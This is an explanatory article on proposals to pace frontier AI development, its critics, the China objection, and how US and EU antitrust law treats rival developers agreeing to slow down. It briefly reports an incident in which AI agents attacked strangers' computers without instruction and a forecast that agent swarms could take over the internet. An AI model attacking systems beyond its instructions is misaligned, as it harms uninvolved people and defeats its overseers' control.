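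Amodei's fifth principle, which he calls pacing the frontier, would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", ABC News reports. It is close to OpenAI's second principle, so the two leading developers now agree on the general form of a limit. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

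Lifland supports the tests and the evaluators, and thinks the government should have the power to block models. But he doubts that disputes over which models are too dangerous can be avoided, because the science of assessing their risks is still poor. He would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which doesn't require judging whether a particular model is safe.

### The dare

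Late on 12 September, the investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop." Regulatory capture is when companies get rules that serve their own interests. The midterm elections were 51 days away.

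The companies have partly met this challenge. OpenAI withheld a model and Anthropic delayed one without waiting for Congress to require it. But November's two flagship releases and Lifland's estimate of two or three days suggest that the race has not slowed noticeably.

However, the companies could have done nothing and still been sincere, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company can want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down alone. Sacks had spent the same day drawing attention to the argument that slowing down lets foreign adversaries catch up. If that argument is right, he was daring the companies to do something that would harm the United States.

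In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't want the company that is winning the race to set its speed. Amodei's request for legislation only partly addresses his objection, because the only steps in force are voluntary ones whose terms the companies chose themselves.

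### The China objection

The most influential argument against slowing down is that China won't. ABC News lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to pacing, and says the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having similar doubts.

The objection rules out any slowdown only if Chinese developers would keep going at full speed whatever the Americans did, they are close enough that even a short American delay would let them pass, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of disaster from racing.

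The second of these is the weakest. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, the Americans could delay their work by six weeks several times without losing that lead. Amodei argues that slowing "from 'extremely fast' to 'only somewhat fast'" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and adds that it has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills on AI and chips for this purpose.

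The objection is much stronger against a slowdown of several years. Even Lifland, who wants such a slowdown, partly accepts the objection. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, he would want the United States to resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

It is unclear whether China would refuse to slow down. The two governments have begun to talk, and during a Chinese state visit in September the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline wouldn't itself slow development, but it could give Chinese officials early and direct news of the next incident like the Hugging Face attack, which did more to change American executives' minds than years of argument had.

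Despite its pushback, the White House supports the first of Amodei's three steps in its Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to work with outside evaluators. It apparently objects more to losing the AI race than to having the companies inspected.

### Those who want a full stop

Other critics think the companies are doing far too little. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a pause and for a ban on the most advanced AI. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

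Besides worrying about authoritarian states, Amodei argues that a full stop would deprive people of great benefits and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Much of this disagreement stems from different estimates of how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent AI. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks many years are necessary, even with AI helping to do the research. Nobody has a reliable way to settle the question. But both estimates are longer than the time the Americans could gain without China's help, so anyone who accepts either one has a strong reason to want negotiations with China soon.

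The critics also dispute Anthropic's reason for being at the frontier. Amodei admits there is "a real tension" because a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' safety standards, but it also speeds up the field. He thinks the influence justifies the acceleration. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

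Mowshowitz likes this method but worries that some candidates may praise the practice only to fit in at Anthropic, and so mislead its rivals about what recruits want. He also thinks that even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate", so raising rivals to that level does too little good to justify speeding up the race. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being first, so Anthropic could slow down much further and still keep some of its influence.

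### Those who doubt the danger

Some people see no reason to slow down. In their view, companies are giving up real benefits, including medical ones, to guard against a speculative disaster. Amodei acknowledges that critics have long accused Anthropic of hype and "doomerism", and that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

He replies that the attack did little damage because the agents were not capable enough to do more. They were already willing to attack strangers' computers without being told to, and agents are quickly becoming more capable. Anthropic and other developers have had similar but less severe incidents, which makes it harder to blame one company's carelessness.

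This argument is persuasive about the direction of the risk but less so about its size or timing. Amodei's forecast can at least be checked. He thought a swarm of agents might become able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. If agents are still nowhere near able to do it by then, his critics will have a better case, though they would have to show that the autumn's precautions were not part of the reason.

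## What competition law lets rivals agree

AI developers may break the law by promising each other to slow down. Promises between rivals are suspect under American competition law, usually called antitrust law, because they usually harm customers.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A literal reading would cover most business contracts, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

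Courts condemn some agreements outright, whatever the companies' motives and without proof that anyone suffered. These "per se" violations include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Restricting output is included because it raises prices, just as fixing them does. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake half as much bread, the price of a loaf will rise even if they never discuss it.

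Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by letting them build a product that neither could build alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

A joint slowdown looks like an output restriction because customers would get fewer or weaker models than under competition. The comparison isn't exact, since research speed is not a quantity of goods, and courts hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar type of agreement outright. But a slowdown might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap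 bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because a company can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, which is nearly the whole argument for a joint slowdown.

Developers could argue that safety is good for competition, for example because people will buy more AI if they trust it. The Just Security article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) favours legal protection for joint safety work but is pessimistic about public safety defences, even under the rule of reason.

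Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and they can collect the full sum from any one of the companies involved. If an illegal slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, their losses would be $240 million and the damages $720 million. For the worst violations, executives can also go to prison for up to ten years.

These rules apply only to agreements. A company may slow down on its own, even because it has seen a rival slow down. The law is therefore most lenient about slowing down alone, which is the riskiest choice in an assurance game. A mutual promise to slow down would reduce that risk, but this is where the law is strictest.

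### From safety findings to release dates

No court seems to have ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so the ratings below are estimates based on how courts have treated comparable agreements in other industries.

| What rivals agree to do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety findings | Very low | Anyone can use them |
| Exchange test methods and reports of incidents | Low | Harmless if they leave out prices, costs and product plans |
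| Test each other's unreleased models | Low to moderate | Testers may learn what a rival is about to sell |
| Meet the same minimum safety standard | Low to moderate | Each can still release whatever passes, but the standard could shut out a competitor |
| Hold back any model that fails a shared test | Moderate to high | It limits output, though only where there is a specific danger |
| Limit how fast capability grows | High | It limits output across the board |
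| Fix release dates or prices | Very high | Courts would probably see an ordinary cartel |

A separate law covers full mergers and forbids those likely to reduce competition substantially. A merger of the two leading developers would be hard to defend.

Rivals take much less legal risk by agreeing on a minimum safety standard than by agreeing not to exceed one. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to avoid competing to fit cleaner equipment first. The government said this had delayed the technology the programme was supposed to produce. The carmakers settled the case.

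Uncertainty about these boundaries already hinders cooperation. Chinese developers have been copying American models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Spotting this requires several companies to compare suspicious accounts. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any special legal protection, so the law can't explain every failure to cooperate. A Just Security article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalry matter too.

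### The lawful routes

Standards bodies are the most familiar way for rivals to cooperate legally. Competitors in many industries write safety standards together, and courts generally allow it if the process is open and fair. But in 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit, a new competitor to steel. The steel makers said plastic was a fire hazard. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust verdict against one of them.

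A 1984 law also lets companies register a joint research venture with the government. Courts then have to judge the venture under the rule of reason, and anyone who sues can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Registration would suit a shared laboratory for safety research but not a pacing agreement, because the law generally doesn't protect a promise to limit the research that members do outside the venture. Just Security adds that registration needs a formal arrangement, so it is little help to a researcher who wants to phone a rival about a newly discovered problem.

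A company that is unsure can ask either federal antitrust agency for advice before acting. The Justice Department will state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues advisory opinions. An answer often takes months and doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing. The agencies' general guidelines on collaboration between competitors didn't prevent such lawsuits either, but companies have had less guidance since the agencies withdrew them in late 2024.

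Government direction offers firmer protection. If a law orders every developer to delay a dangerous model, they can comply without promising each other anything. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. An official's informal encouragement is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that the government had known about and tolerated their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants an antitrust defence. The government used the Act this way in 2020 for makers and distributors of medical supplies. Using it for AI would require an administration that wanted the companies to coordinate.

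Congress could also write an exemption. It did so for cybersecurity in 2015, twenty months after the agencies announced that antitrust should not prevent companies from sharing information about threats. The announcement alone had not reassured companies enough.

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a similar bill for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, on 23 July 2026. It would protect exchanges of information and help on six types of risk, including weapons development, loss of control over AI, and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training, use or release of AI, so it could cover much of what Amodei proposed.

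Companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice before any joint delay, describing the risk and the restriction. They could start the delay as soon as they had given notice, without the department's approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that reducing the risk was their only purpose, or nearly so. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase the danger overall.

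The bill tests companies' motives rather than the harm to competition, so a sincere delay would stay protected even if it harmed customers a great deal. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier version that Representative Bob Latta offered in June, was stricter. It required notice to the FTC as well, and denied protection if either agency determined that the companies were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

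*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, says that price-fixing and dividing up markets would stay illegal. The bill states this explicitly for exchanges of information but not for joint delays, which is another weakness in the drafting. A court would probably reach the same result for joint delays through the exclusive-purpose test, but one more sentence in the bill would settle it.

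### The European Union's test

European law also bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including agreements to limit technical development. An agreement is exempt if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts nothing beyond what is necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint safety research could often meet these conditions. Felstead quotes an EU regulation under which research partnerships are expected to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills.

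A general slowdown would be harder to defend legally, because its purpose is to limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales, which would be about $8 billion for a developer with Anthropic's current revenue. An American exemption would not protect a developer from such a fine.

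### Sued for slowing down and for not stopping

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made an agreement to slow down, largely in public, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed it the same day. The plaintiffs allege that slower progress harms them by making a subscription worth less. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that they believe the coordination began months earlier.

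The weakest point in a complaint would be the claim that there was an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, a complaint has had to include facts that suggest a real agreement and not just similar behaviour. Musk's endorsement was three words long, Hassabis wrote that the details still needed work, and nobody named a speed or a date.

Making an agreement in public doesn't make it legal. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors after a cinema manager sent them all the same letter proposing terms. Each could see that the others had received it, and they largely adopted its terms. The AI companies' behaviour doesn't fit that pattern well, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released flagship models in November and neither has matched the other's delays. The weeks of joint safety work that OpenAI disclosed in September may be more useful to the plaintiffs, because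 they show that three of the companies were talking privately. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the companies agreed on pace.

Proving the harm would also be difficult, because it would require estimating how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged agreement and what the difference was worth to a subscriber. In September the case was still at the complaint stage. Defendants usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss such a case. If this one survives, the judge will also have to decide whether the subscribers can sue as a group.

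The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

Two months later, on 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in San Francisco for the opposite reason. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

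A company could satisfy both sets of plaintiffs by stopping on its own or by obeying a court order, since neither requires an agreement with a rival. But executives' public statements can still be used against them in the two suits. The nonprofits can quote a warning about the danger as an admission, and subscribers can cite support for a rival's plan to reduce that danger as evidence of a conspiracy. Lawyers may therefore advise executives to say less, which would make cooperation harder because rivals in an assurance game need to know what the others are willing to do.

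### The argument over an exemption

In September Amodei asked the government to mediate discussions between the companies, or at least to allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration called the bid "moat-digging"; in business, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out.

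The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had made the same accusation on 15 September, as a personal opinion. He was reacting to companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump has objected on nearly opposite grounds, questioning why the companies would want regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

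The administration had praised the rivalry well before this. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, called it a blessing that at least five frontier laboratories were overtaking each other on benchmarks (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). In April, Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies breaking the rules on collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

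Congress is divided over whether to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow exemption in one draft of the annual defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

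Altman is right that most of the safety work the companies now do together need not wait for an antitrust exemption, because it falls in the upper, lower-risk rows of the table of legal risk. A binding limit on capability falls near the bottom, so Amodei has good reason to want the government's permission first.

Lawyers disagree mainly about whether companies need a new law or only clearer advice. The Just Security article argues for a new law on the grounds that only Congress can protect companies from private lawsuits and state claims. Its writers work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the Senate bill's sponsors on it. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,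 call the request for an exemption a ruse.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and most often they said agency guidance would be enough. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies should trade off competition against safety at all. That doubt is a reason to worry about guidance as well as exemptions, because if the law doesn't allow safety to excuse an agreed slowdown, an agency can promise not to prosecute it but can't make it legal.

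### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Ferguson's charge is plausible, because a slowdown would spare the leading companies some of the expense of staying ahead. But it would also make their computing commitments harder to pay for. Whether a slowdown protects them depends a good deal on what they agree to limit.

Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of a smaller rival. If a safety threshold stops the leader for three months and the rival hasn't reached it yet, the lead shrinks to three months. A capability ceiling like this helps followers catch up, at least until they reach it themselves. If every developer instead has to work at half speed, their order stays the same, and the rival needs twelve months rather than six to reach the leader's present level.

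Limits on how companies use their computers could hurt newcomers more than established companies. In Larsen and Dean's example, research falls to 19% of each company's computing. An established company loses about 70% of its research computing but can use the freed computers to serve customers. A young laboratory that had devoted 95% of its computers to research would lose 80% of its research computing and might have no customers to serve.

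Compulsory testing has a similar effect, because much of its cost doesn't depend on a company's size. Anthropic expects to invest at least $200 million a year in its evaluation work with Accenture. That is about 0.25% of its yearly sales, but it would be 4% of the $5 billion that Thinking Machines was reportedly raising. Nobody has proposed making small companies spend that much. California's 2025 law applies its main duties only to large developers, and a federal rule could do the same.

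Sharing safety findings does not entrench any developer if the findings are public, but if only members of a group can see them, outsiders have to repeat the work. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-ups among its members.

Four safeguards would make a pacing agreement harder to abuse, and the Senate bill contains little of them.

| Safeguard | What it would make harder | Drawback | In the Senate bill? |
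|---|---|---|---|
| Public terms | Hidden deals on prices or launch dates | Could reveal a dangerous capability | No; notices to the government stay secret |
| Government presence | Side deals during safety talks | Officials can favour particular companies | Only advance notice |
| Expiry date | Keeping limits after the danger has passed | Protection may lapse too soon | No |
| Open membership | Shutting out newcomers | More companies to monitor | No, but small companies could make their own agreements |

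Secrecy is the easiest of these to fix. A notice might describe how a model could help someone build a weapon, and that part should stay confidential. The restriction itself, such as a three-month delay for models above a threshold, could be public so customers and smaller developers could object to it.

Expiry dates are harder to get right. The cybersecurity exemption of 2015 was temporary, and political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay its long-term renewal, ArcaMax reports. A draft House bill on AI would extend it through fiscal 2035. If an exemption for pacing lapsed in the same way, companies might have to abandon their agreement just when the models had become more dangerous. Congress could avoid this by requiring short agreements under a longer exemption, so that companies would have to justify each renewal of their agreement but wouldn't have to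 wait for Congress to act.

Opening an agreement to all developers would answer much of the complaint that it shields established ones from new competitors, provided that joining was cheap and the rules were the same for everyone. Open membership would not help a newcomer if the rules held every member to the same pace of development, because the newcomer could not catch up while following them.
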